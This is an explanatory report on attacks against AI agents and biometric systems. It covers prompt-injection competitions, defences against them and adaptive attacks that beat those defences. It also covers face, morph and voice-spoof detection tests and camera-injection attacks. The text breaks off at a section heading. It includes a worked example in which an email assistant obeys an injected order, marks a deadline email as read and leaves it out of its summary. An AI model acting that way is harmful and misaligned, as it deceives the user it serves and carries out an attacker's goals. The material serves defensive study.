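An attacker who can't reach a model's training data can still attack the finished model with prompt injection. The attacker either types malicious text into the model (direct injection) or plants it in an email, web page or file that the model reads (indirect injection). Researchers often call a direct injection meant to get around the developer's rules a jailbreak.

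In an indirect injection, the user is the victim. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that the user of an email assistant has nothing to gain by attacking it, because it can only do what the user can already do. But a user can gain by attacking a company's chatbot, as in their example of a customer who tries to get a large discount on a car from it.

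Indirect attacks seem to work more often than direct ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. The average success rate was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. A likely reason is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, whereas an injected instruction, such as one to send an email, may look harmless by itself. These figures are averages of separate success rates, so they differ from the share of all attempts that succeeded, which was only about 3.4%.

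### One injection through an email assistant

A language model can't send or delete an email. It writes a request to use a tool, and an ordinary program carries out the request. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give an example that shows where an attack could be stopped:

1. Untrusted text: an attacker sends the user an email that looks like marketing but contains an order to the assistant.
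2. Reading: the user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails. The program fetches the inbox and puts the messages, including the attacker's, into the model's input.
3. Model decision: the model follows the attacker's order as well as the user's request.
4. Tool call: the model asks the program to mark an email about a contract deadline as read, and the program does so.
5. Harm: the assistant's summary leaves out the deadline and doesn't mention the change. The user misses the deadline.

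A conventional control can reliably block step 4. The user only asked the assistant to check his mail, so the program can open the mailbox with read-only permission. Any request from the model to mark the email then fails. A mail filter might stop the message at step 1, but the attacker can write from a genuine account.

However, read-only permission doesn't protect the summary. The model can leave out a line without using a tool, so the user may still miss the deadline, although the email stays marked as unread.

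The program can stop an attacker from using the assistant to leak confidential mail by letting it send email only to recipients inside the company. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the assistant might still email an employee and ask him to approve something dangerous.

### A public competition on agents

Dziemian and colleagues tested such attacks in a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools such as email, wrote code or operated a graphical interface.

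In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, could see the conversation up to that point, and knew exactly which harmful action to cause. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the action and a language model judged that the agent's final answer hid it from the user.

The participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in the main rounds, they succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

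More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded against them 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than general ability. Attacks on the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, transferred best. When the researchers reran 44 attacks that had beaten it, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the rerun attacks that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

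Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to a single-turn attack, because a real attacker would know much less about the conversation and the tools. That reasoning is sound with respect to knowledge, but the rates also average over beginners and careless attempts, and a few skilled participants contributed a large share of the successes. An expert with the same information would probably do better than the average.

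### What developers reported in 2026

Some developers now publish prompt-injection results in a model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives separate results for different kinds of agent. Anthropic ran the three tests itself, using an automated attacker from Gray Swan for two and attacks by professional testers for the third. The table shows the results with the model's extended reasoning switched on.

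| Agent's task | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios beaten, alone / with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automated, tuned on earlier models | 200 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 / 4 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | Automated, tuned on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 / 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | Professional testers | 10 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 / 0 of 129 |

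In the first two tests, the safeguards are probes that look for injected instructions in tool outputs. The browser test adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. Attacks on the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 31.5% of browser attempts without safeguards and 0.08% with them.

The agent had no failures in the browser test's 129 scenarios, which is impressive but doesn't prove that it is immune. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The coding test was also less adaptive than its description suggests, because the automated attacker had practised on older models, not on Opus 5. Anthropic was still setting up a public bounty programme in which people could attack Opus 5 directly.

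Anthropic also compared models from several developers on 1,130 attacks selected from another Gray Swan competition, with 28 new scenarios. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models as customers receive them, so safeguards shouldn't explain its lead. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own model against competitors' and had helped choose the attacks.

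*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI scored its newer GPT-6 Sol at 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the second score is the share of attacks that failed, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. OpenAI's scores can't be compared with Anthropic's figures, which come from different attacks.

Even results from one developer don't form a simple trend. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment in February 2026, while the later Opus 4.8 had a failure rate of 7.03% in coding. Either the newer model was worse or the test had become harder. Opus 4.6 also did worse on a graphical interface than in coding. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

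### How a small success rate grows

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single strong attack on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38%, for ten attempts and over 99% for 100. The measured rates were 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100.

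The formula overestimates because the attempts aren't independent. Some scenarios are harder to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of the scenarios and work 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. One attempt then succeeds 0.63 × 7.5% = 4.7% of the time on average. At least one of ten attempts succeeds in 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰) = 34% of scenarios, and at least one of 100 in 63%. This mixture fits all three measurements, although others could too.

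A low success rate per attempt therefore protects a user only if the attacker gets few attempts. Anthropic argues that repeated attempts also make detection more likely, which is true if someone is monitoring for attacks. But an attacker can send one message to many people instead. At a success rate of 0.2%, an injection sent to 1,000 assistants would succeed twice on average. Because all the assistants would run the same model on the same text, the successes would probably cluster, with most messages failing everywhere and a few working on many assistants at once.

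### Defences that make success less likely

Most defences try to stop the model from following injected instructions. A developer can mark the untrusted text, train the model to ignore instructions in it, or add an attack detector. These defences are probabilistic because they all depend on a model giving the right answer.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 such defences in October 2025. Most had reported success rates near zero for attackers, usually against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, as Athalye and colleagues had done with image classifiers. They tested four groups:

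- Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) use a separate model to detect attacks.
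- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check. Data Sentinel tests whether the untrusted text distracts a second model from a secret task. MELON runs the agent again without the user's request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls.

For jailbreaks, an automatic judge classified answers as harmful or not, and the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. For most of the injection defences, they used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks that automatically checks whether the agent has done what the attacker wanted. An automated search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and received the system's response to each. A scenario counted as beaten if one attack succeeded.

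The table shows the AgentDojo results for the defences added to ordinary models. All the figures except those in the last column are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
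| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Fixed attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios. Among the other defences, adaptive attacks succeeded in 96% of scenarios against MetaSecAlign, up from a reported 2%, in 98% against RPO, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attackers switched the model to a different task, which it then performed with over 80% accuracy.

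Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Among individuals who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%.

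These results are strong evidence against claims of near-zero risk, but they don't show that the defences are useless. An attacker who sends an email normally can't watch the victim's agent and try again 800 times. Spotlighting also reduced the search's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, so the researchers' conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness seems too broad. In one scenario of the human competition, MELON cut the success rate per submission against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. Some rates rose when a defence was added, probably because different people attacked or had learned from earlier attempts, so small differences in these figures mean little.

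Detectors can also make the agent less useful. With Protect AI or PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of the users' tasks, compared with 74% without them. PromptGuard had little effect on ordinary tasks, but during an attack it can keep the agent from completing a task because it discards the whole email or document, including information that the user needs. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that, in one test, an agent with PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks under attack.

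The same article, from November 2026, suggests that training on a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker model. Researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two automated tools to attack a small model, then retrained it separately on each tool's findings. One tool found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. At worst, new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other model. The difference could be chance in one test this small, but the larger collection also produced the weaker agent in two of the three other comparisons. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, since many of the attacks were the same idea in different words.

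They then rewarded the tool for finding new kinds of attack and trained the agent to check whether each action served the user's request. Standard attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The retrained agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, so better security doesn't always make an agent less useful. The defence is still probabilistic, though, and a different attacker might succeed more often.

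### Defences that limit what the agent can do

A deterministic defence assumes that an injection may fool the model and uses ordinary software to restrict what happens next. The read-only mailbox is a simple example. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the general principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six design patterns:

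- Action selector: the model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results.
- Plan then execute: the model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, and the program allows no others.
- Map-reduce: a separate copy of the model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Another step combines the answers.
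- Dual LLM: one model can use tools but never reads untrusted text. Another reads the text but has no tools, and its answers go into variables that the first model can pass on without seeing their contents.
- Code then execute: the model writes a complete program for the task before the program reads any untrusted text.
- Context minimisation: the system removes the user's prompt once it has chosen the action, so the prompt can't influence the final answer.

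The best-known code-then-execute system is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, the model writes a program that reads the calendar, uses a second model, which has no tools, to format the entries, and emails the result to the boss. The program fixes the control flow, meaning the steps and their order, and the calendar entries pass through those steps as data. An instruction planted in a calendar invitation can't add another email or change the recipient, because the program was written before the assistant read the invitation.

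This resembles the parameterised query that protects a database from SQL injection, but the second model can still follow the planted text. The attacker could therefore change the contents of the email to the boss, but not its recipient. The risk is greater when the user asks the assistant to reply to the attacker's email with information from the user's inbox, because the injection may cause the second model to include something confidential in the reply to the attacker.

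Another safeguard, information-flow control, labels each piece of data by its source or secrecy and blocks forbidden combinations, such as confidential text in an email to an outsider. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* names Microsoft's FIDES as using this method to prevent indirect injections deterministically. The guarantee depends on correct labels and rules. If the rules let the assistant send confidential text to colleagues, an attacker may still be able to misuse that permission.

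Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their AgentDojo tests. They reasoned that the attacks would be guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios, because the injected text can't affect a plan the model has already made. They added that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more optimistic about email assistants. They think the steps of these tasks should rarely depend on untrusted text, so most users would lose little. The two views are compatible, because an assistant can plan in advance how to summarise a project or announce a holiday, but not how to "do what Anna's email says", where the email determines the steps. Similarly, a database assistant that must plan in advance can't use its first results to decide whether it needs another query.

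The missed deadline shows why the choice of pattern matters. A fixed program would stop the assistant from marking the email as read, but if one model read the whole inbox, the attacker's message could still make that model omit the deadline from the summary. With map-reduce, a separate copy of the model would read each email and report only whether that email was urgent. The attacker could falsely claim that their own email was urgent, but couldn't affect the copy that read the email about the deadline.

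Developers can also ask the user to approve each important action. This works well for an occasional email on a large screen, but less well with a voice assistant or with dozens of requests a day, when tired users approve actions without checking them. Even a careful user may miss information that an attacker has hidden in characters the screen doesn't display.

### What the benchmarks leave out

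A benchmark measures whether an attack works once someone tries it, not how often criminals try, what they gain or whether the victim's security team notices. Dziemian and colleagues' success rate also counts a wrongly marked email the same as a backdoor in a company's code, although the damage may be very different.

The tests make attacks easier than in reality in some ways and harder in others. Real attackers usually can't see the user's conversation or test their text on the victim's own system. But they may send several messages over weeks, whereas the agents in Dziemian and colleagues' competition faced one injection in one turn. Attackers may also use entry points that the competition didn't cover. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the company Ox Security reports hidden instructions in add-on tools and "skills" that users install in their agents. Users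 may trust these tools and skills more than a stranger's email.

Fixed tests also go out of date. Anthropic stopped reporting one Gray Swan benchmark because several successive models scored at or near the maximum, and replaced it with the harder one on which Opus 5 scored 2.0%. A later model may do even better and still be vulnerable to an attack not yet in the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

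## Standardised tests of biometric systems with fakes shown to the sensor

Laboratories test biometric systems more formally than researchers test language models, using agreed definitions, standard error rates and large collections of fakes. For presentation attacks, the definitions and error rates come from the international standard ISO/IEC 30107. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) use them in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* to test face software separately against impersonators, such as a fraudster trying to access a victim's bank account, and concealers, such as a banned gambler entering a casino. NIST calls concealment "evasion", but the term covers much more when used for attacks on classifiers.

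An impersonator needs a fake that closely resembles one particular person, whereas someone concealing their identity only needs one that stops them looking like themselves.

### How detectors recognise a fake

Passive detection analyses the picture without requiring the user to do anything. A printed photo may have visible edges, a screen may add a faint grid of pixels, and silicone reflects light differently from skin. A trained model can detect these traces. Passive software works with any camera, and even on pictures submitted later, such as a passport photo taken in a shop.

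In challenge and response, also called active detection, the system prompts the user to blink or turn their head. A printed photo can't do either, and a recorded video will fail if the prompt is unpredictable, but a person wearing a mask can still turn their head.

Special hardware gives the detector information that an ordinary picture lacks. A time-of-flight sensor measures how long light takes to return from each point, which reveals that a photo is flat. A face on a phone screen nearly disappears in a near-infrared image, because the screen emits hardly any near-infrared light. A solid mask has realistic depth, though its material may still show that it is fake. Operators can use such sensors only if they control the device, and a bank doesn't when its customers use their own laptops.

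### Two error rates and one threshold

A detector gives each presentation a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a presentation counts as fake. Lowering the threshold reduces APCER, the share of attacks accepted, but raises BPCER, the share of genuine presentations rejected.

Suppose genuine presentations score 0 on average and attacks score 3, each on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A bank receives 100,000 log-in attempts, of which 100 are attacks. The table shows the result at three thresholds.

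| Threshold | BPCER | APCER | Genuine users rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 25% | 1% | About 25,000 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | About 6,700 | 7 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 25% | About 1,000 | 25 |

The detector is the same in every row. Even at the highest threshold, it rejects about 13 genuine users for every attack it stops, because attacks are rare. The middle row gives the equal error rate (EER), the value at which the two error rates are equal. Voice researchers often use the EER to summarise a detector in one number.

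Ngan and colleagues report APCER at a BPCER of 1% for operators who need to avoid inconveniencing many people, such as those running automatic border gates. They also report BPCER at an APCER of 1% for operators more concerned about fraud, such as banks. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On one attack type, an algorithm from the British company iProov came first by the measure meant for banks and joint last by the one meant for border gates. It failed to process 1.6% of the genuine images, and NIST counted each failure as a rejection, so its BPCER could not fall to 1%.

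### NIST's test of 82 face detectors

In early 2023, NIST received 82 algorithms from 45 developers and ran them on its own computers. It tested only passive software, using roughly 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. The test excluded special hardware, challenges to the user and video fed in behind the camera. All nine attack types were publicly documented, so the developers could have prepared for them. NIST named only the types that several developers detected well. It did not disclose which others it used, to discourage developers from tuning their software to those types.

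The table shows the share of impersonation attacks missed at a BPCER of 1%. The last column is for four algorithms whose scores NIST added together.

| Attack type | Images | Best algorithm | Tenth-best algorithm | Four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or a screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% | 0% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% | 0% |
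| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% | 0.4% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% | 10% |

A photo held up to the camera is an easy attack to detect, and four algorithms missed none. Type 4 attacks were hard for all the algorithms to detect. A buyer can infer little about the rest of the market from the best algorithms, since the median algorithm missed about 90% of type 1 attacks.

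Combining algorithms helps when they make different mistakes. If one gives a mask a low score and the other three give it high ones, the sum may still exceed the threshold. Summing the scores reduced the miss rate for type 1 from 7% to 0.4% but hardly improved it for type 4, presumably because all four algorithms missed the same fakes. NIST chose the four partly for their results on these images, so the gain on new images may be smaller. Each algorithm took 2.0 to 3.7 seconds on NIST's machines, so running all four one after another would take about 11 seconds.

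Concealment was harder to detect. Only 27 algorithms attempted to detect it, and the best missed 62% of type 4 attacks. NIST reduced this to 26% by combining four algorithms, but the combination did worse than the best single algorithm on two other attack types. On zoomed-in photos, for example, the combination missed 15% and the best single algorithm missed 6%.

Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* told businesses that these results showed the best products could catch most attempts. But in NIST's own announcement, Ngan said that some algorithms could catch two or three types, "but none caught them all". The trade publication is right about photos held up to a camera. Ngan's reading is safer for a bank that has to choose one product without knowing which fake it will face.

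### Homeland Security's tests with volunteers and phones

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested how systems handle confused users and old phones, which stored images don't show, at a site in Maryland. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes a first round with six active and 15 passive systems, 660 people and more than 1,200 presentation attacks.

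Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of attacks using photos and screens, and the worst missed 88%. The active systems accepted genuine users less often than the passive ones did, with rates from 41% to 94% and a median of 85%. The error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. The median passive system made no errors with genuine users, though the worst accepted only 62% of them. Results also varied by phone model.

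Two passive systems stopped every attack. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, the one from the company ID R&D missed the usability target on one of the three phones, and the other missed it on all three.

The department ran a further round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, in 2025. The results came out in March 2026 and covered six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives figures for three of them:

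| System | Kind | BPCER | APCER | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | Below 0.5% | 1.7% | Met every threshold |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 4.8% | 3.3% | Met every threshold |
| PAD-A 2 | Active | About 6% | 0% | Missed the 5% limit on BPCER |

Eight of the 12 passive systems met the requirement for genuine users, but only Paravision's met the requirement for attacks. Idemia's system passed with an APCER of 3.3%, so if the same limit applied to both kinds of system, the other 11 passive systems must each have had a higher APCER. Paravision's passive software also took less of the user's time, running in 2.3 seconds, while an average transaction with Idemia's took 23 seconds.

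The two top vendors could each claim to have done best. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), a press release, states that Identy.io's active system was the only one of the 18 to stop every attack, which identifies it as PAD-A 2. Paravision (2026) claimed to have beaten the best active system on both security and user experience. That is true if the best active system is Idemia's, but Identy.io's was more secure than Paravision's, although it rejected more genuine users. The comparison is also uneven because the department tested passive systems on samples it had already collected and active systems on real people.

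The tests grouped attacks by the effort they require. Facephi, another vendor, describes class A as printouts and pictures on a screen, class B as paper masks and video playback, and class C as sophisticated fakes that need special equipment and significant investment. More effort doesn't always make a fake harder to detect. The company Aware reported that its passive system stopped every class C attack, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. If Identy.io's system was the only one to stop everything, Aware's must have missed some of the simpler fakes.

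Two passive systems stopped every attack in the first round, and none did in the second. The entrants changed between rounds and the attacks may have too, so this doesn't mean detection got worse.

### Passport photos that match two people

In face morphing, the attacker blends photographs of two people into one face that resembles both. One of the two, an accomplice with a clean record, applies for a passport with the morph, and the clerk accepts it because it looks enough like the applicant. Either person can then travel on that passport.

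Suppose a face matcher measures a distance of 1.0 between photographs of two travellers and accepts any pair closer than 0.6. The two photographs don't match each other, but a morph halfway between them is 0.5 from each and matches both. When the second traveller shows the border camera his own living face, a detector of masks and printouts finds nothing wrong, because the fake is the morphed photograph in the passport.

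In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported data from Ngan on matchers from five leading developers. Over seven years, their errors on ordinary photographs had fallen markedly, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. One reason may be that a matcher has to tolerate ageing and bad lighting, and that tolerance also makes it more likely to accept a morph.

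NIST therefore tests separate morph detectors. A single-image detector receives only the suspect photo, as when a passport office handles a new application. A differential detector also receives a picture known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate, and can use it to detect traces of a second person in the suspect photo. NIST's *FATE MORPH* now calls the share of missed morphs MACER and the share of genuine photos wrongly flagged BSCER, in line with the newer standard ISO/IEC 20059.

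Detection was poor when the tests began. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that single-image detectors generally missed over 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag only 1% of genuine photos. The exception was a University of Bologna detector, which missed 5% of the morphs made with the university's own method. Differential detectors also missed most morphs at that setting.

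By May 2026, a leading differential detector caught about 72% of morphs while flagging one genuine photo in 100. This is a large improvement, although NIST has changed its collection of morphs over the years. It most recently added two methods based on diffusion, the technique behind many AI image generators. The detector is still hard to use at a border. If 100 of a million travellers carried morphs, it would catch about 72 and flag about 10,000 innocent people. NIST's public ranking uses a stricter false-alarm limit of 0.3%, which would still mean about 3,000 false alarms. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards.

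According to NIST's guidelines of August 2025, as summarised in CADE's *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud*, single-image detectors can be highly accurate if they were trained on morphs from the same software, but their accuracy drops sharply with other methods. Passport officials can also search the whole photo database with the new picture to see whether it strongly resembles several people. Taking the photograph at the office is probably the best remedy, because the applicant then cannot submit a morph.

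### Cloned voices and unfamiliar synthesis methods

Telephone banks may recognise customers by voice, and speech software can imitate a voice from recordings. Early researchers tested their detectors on small private collections containing only a few kinds of fake. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) notes that such detectors may fail on other kinds. The ASVspoof challenges were meant to solve this problem by giving all researchers the same large collection. Some earlier editions included recordings replayed to a microphone. The fifth tests detectors on digital files, as if a fraudster had posted them online or fed them into a telephone line.

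*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers made the fakes harder to detect. One group of contributors built speech synthesisers, and the organisers used their output to train stand-in detectors. Another group then cloned voices, checked the clones against the stand-ins and tuned its software to evade them. The organisers also added filters to some fakes, designed to cause errors in the detector or the voice matcher. The main test had 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes.

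Two detectors that had done well on earlier collections had equal error rates (EERs) of 29% and 36%. The best challenge entrant limited to the official training data had an EER of 8.61%, and the best entrant also allowed to use outside data and pretrained speech models had one of 2.59%.

An equal error rate (EER) makes a detector look better than it would in use, because the evaluator sets the threshold already knowing which recordings are fake, whereas an operator must set it beforehand. The organisers also scored entries at a preset threshold of about −0.64, counting recordings above it as genuine. Several leading entries, including the one with the 2.59% EER, had scores scaled from 0 to 1, so they would have accepted every fake at that threshold. Adjusting the scores is easy, but a bank would need suitable recordings to do it.

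Error rates on this collection have since fallen. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's paper on its own product, cites an academic leaderboard on which four commercial detectors have EERs between 0.38% and 0.79%. The vendor reports that its own detector's EER is more than 18 times lower than the challenge's best, or under 0.15%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the challenge results, because the developers of the newer detectors worked after the collection was known and may have trained on much more data.

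A detector with a low average error rate can also perform much worse against some attacks. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a detector with an overall EER of 3.60%, but the EER ranged from 0.48% for one speech generator to 7.74% for another, which a fraudster would naturally choose.

The 16 kinds of fake in the test differed from those in the training data, but not always by much. At least seven were built by adding a new component, noise or a misleading filter to methods in the development data, which entrants could also use. Unfamiliar methods can be much harder to detect. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) tested two detectors on speech made with neural audio codecs, which compress sound into a short code and rebuild it. Random guessing would give an EER of 50%. The detectors had EERs of 8% to 9% on ASVspoof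 5, but 31% to 33% on one set of codec speech and 41% to 45% on another.

When trained only on codec speech, the same designs had EERs as low as about 10% on the easier of the two codec sets, but 52% and 68% on ASVspoof 5, which is worse than guessing. Each version had mostly learned the traces of particular software. Some phone and internet services may use such codecs to transmit genuine speech, so a detector that flags these traces as fake could reject honest callers.

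Errors on genuine speech matter in ASVspoof 5 as well. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports that one of its detectors identified every kind of fake almost perfectly but did badly on genuine recordings. The paper attributes this to compression, in the belief that the organisers had compressed only the genuine recordings. Wang and colleagues state that they compressed both kinds, so that explanation is at best incomplete. The result still shows that a poor EER can come from rejecting genuine speech rather than accepting fakes.

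### What a fixed test can establish

A fixed test gives every product the same fakes, so it can rank products, expose bad ones and show whether a new version is worse. The worst system in Homeland Security's first round accepted 88% of photos and screens, which is why a buyer should insist on such a test.

A pass also puts an upper limit on the likely error rate for similar fakes. An algorithm that missed none of NIST's 1,417 photo attacks probably misses fewer than 0.2% of similar ones, at the 95% confidence level. The same result on the 207 silicone masks gives a limit of about 1.4%. These limits don't apply to fakes made differently, even if the difference is small. One algorithm from Alice Biometrics missed no photo attacks when the edge of the photo or tablet and the attacker's hands were normally visible. When the picture showed only the face, it fell out of the top ten, which means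 it missed about 6% or more.

Real attackers can look for such changes. Someone with the same banking app can try different materials on their own account until one works, then use it against a victim. The method only has to beat this one product. NIST's test uses stored images, which can't change in response to the detector, so its error rates can't account for this kind of search.

Researchers who test machine-learning defences now expect such a search, like the one Nasr and colleagues ran against defences for language models. In ASVspoof 5, contributors tuned their fakes against the organisers' stand-in detectors rather than the entrants' own, as in a transfer attack. The fakes were then fixed, but entrants could keep adjusting their detectors, because they could submit results up to four times a day and see their scores on part of the test.

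An adaptive test of a face detector would give a skilled team the product, a budget and a deadline, and report the cheapest fake that worked. It would cost more than a test on stored images and be harder to repeat, since another team might have better ideas. Attackers also work more slowly with physical fakes, because each new mask takes time and materials and somebody has to wear it in front of a camera, whereas a program can try hundreds of prompt injections automatically. A limit on failed attempts therefore protects a bank better against masks than against prompt injections, unless the attacker can experiment on their own account.

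## Experiments that bypass the biometric sensor or exploit the matcher

In a biometric injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds fake biometric data into the system. Other attacks exploit the matcher. An attacker can wear patterned glasses to cause recognition errors, search for one fingerprint or face that the matcher accepts for many people, or reconstruct a face from a stolen template.

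### How an injection attack avoids the screen detector

The ISO/IEC draft of *Biometric data injection attack detection* describes two main groups of methods for injecting false data into the stream. In the first, the attacker makes the service accept a false capture device, such as software that imitates a webcam or a whole phone. In the second, the real camera keeps working, but the attacker replaces its images before they reach the recognition software.

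Phones are harder to attack than computers, because the attacker usually has to alter the phone's system or the app. But the attacker owns the device and can work on it unobserved. French researchers quoted in Biometric Update's *Highly scalable biometric injection spoof attacks on the way* considered web browsers even more vulnerable than phones, because a simple webcam simulator is enough to attack them.

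The draft sorts instruments, the false data itself, into three categories:

- An unmodified sample is a genuine recording of the victim, replayed from an earlier session or taken from social media.
- A modified sample is usually a deepfake, either prepared in advance or generated live while the attacker moves and speaks.
- An artificial sample shows a face that belongs to nobody, which is useful for opening an account under a false identity.

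Carta explains why good screen detection encourages injection. If an attacker plays a convincing deepfake of a bank's customer on a tablet in front of the camera, leading detectors will easily recognise the screen. An injected video never passes through a screen and a lens, so it has none of a screen's traces and loses little or no quality, leaving only the face itself for the detector to analyse. A product can therefore do very well in a test with photos and screens and still be easy to fool when the same pictures are injected.

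According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts at the European Association for Biometrics regard presentation attacks as mostly manual and small in scale, whereas a working injection method can be reused many times. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes criminals already combining face swaps with camera injection.

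### Experiments on face liveness checks

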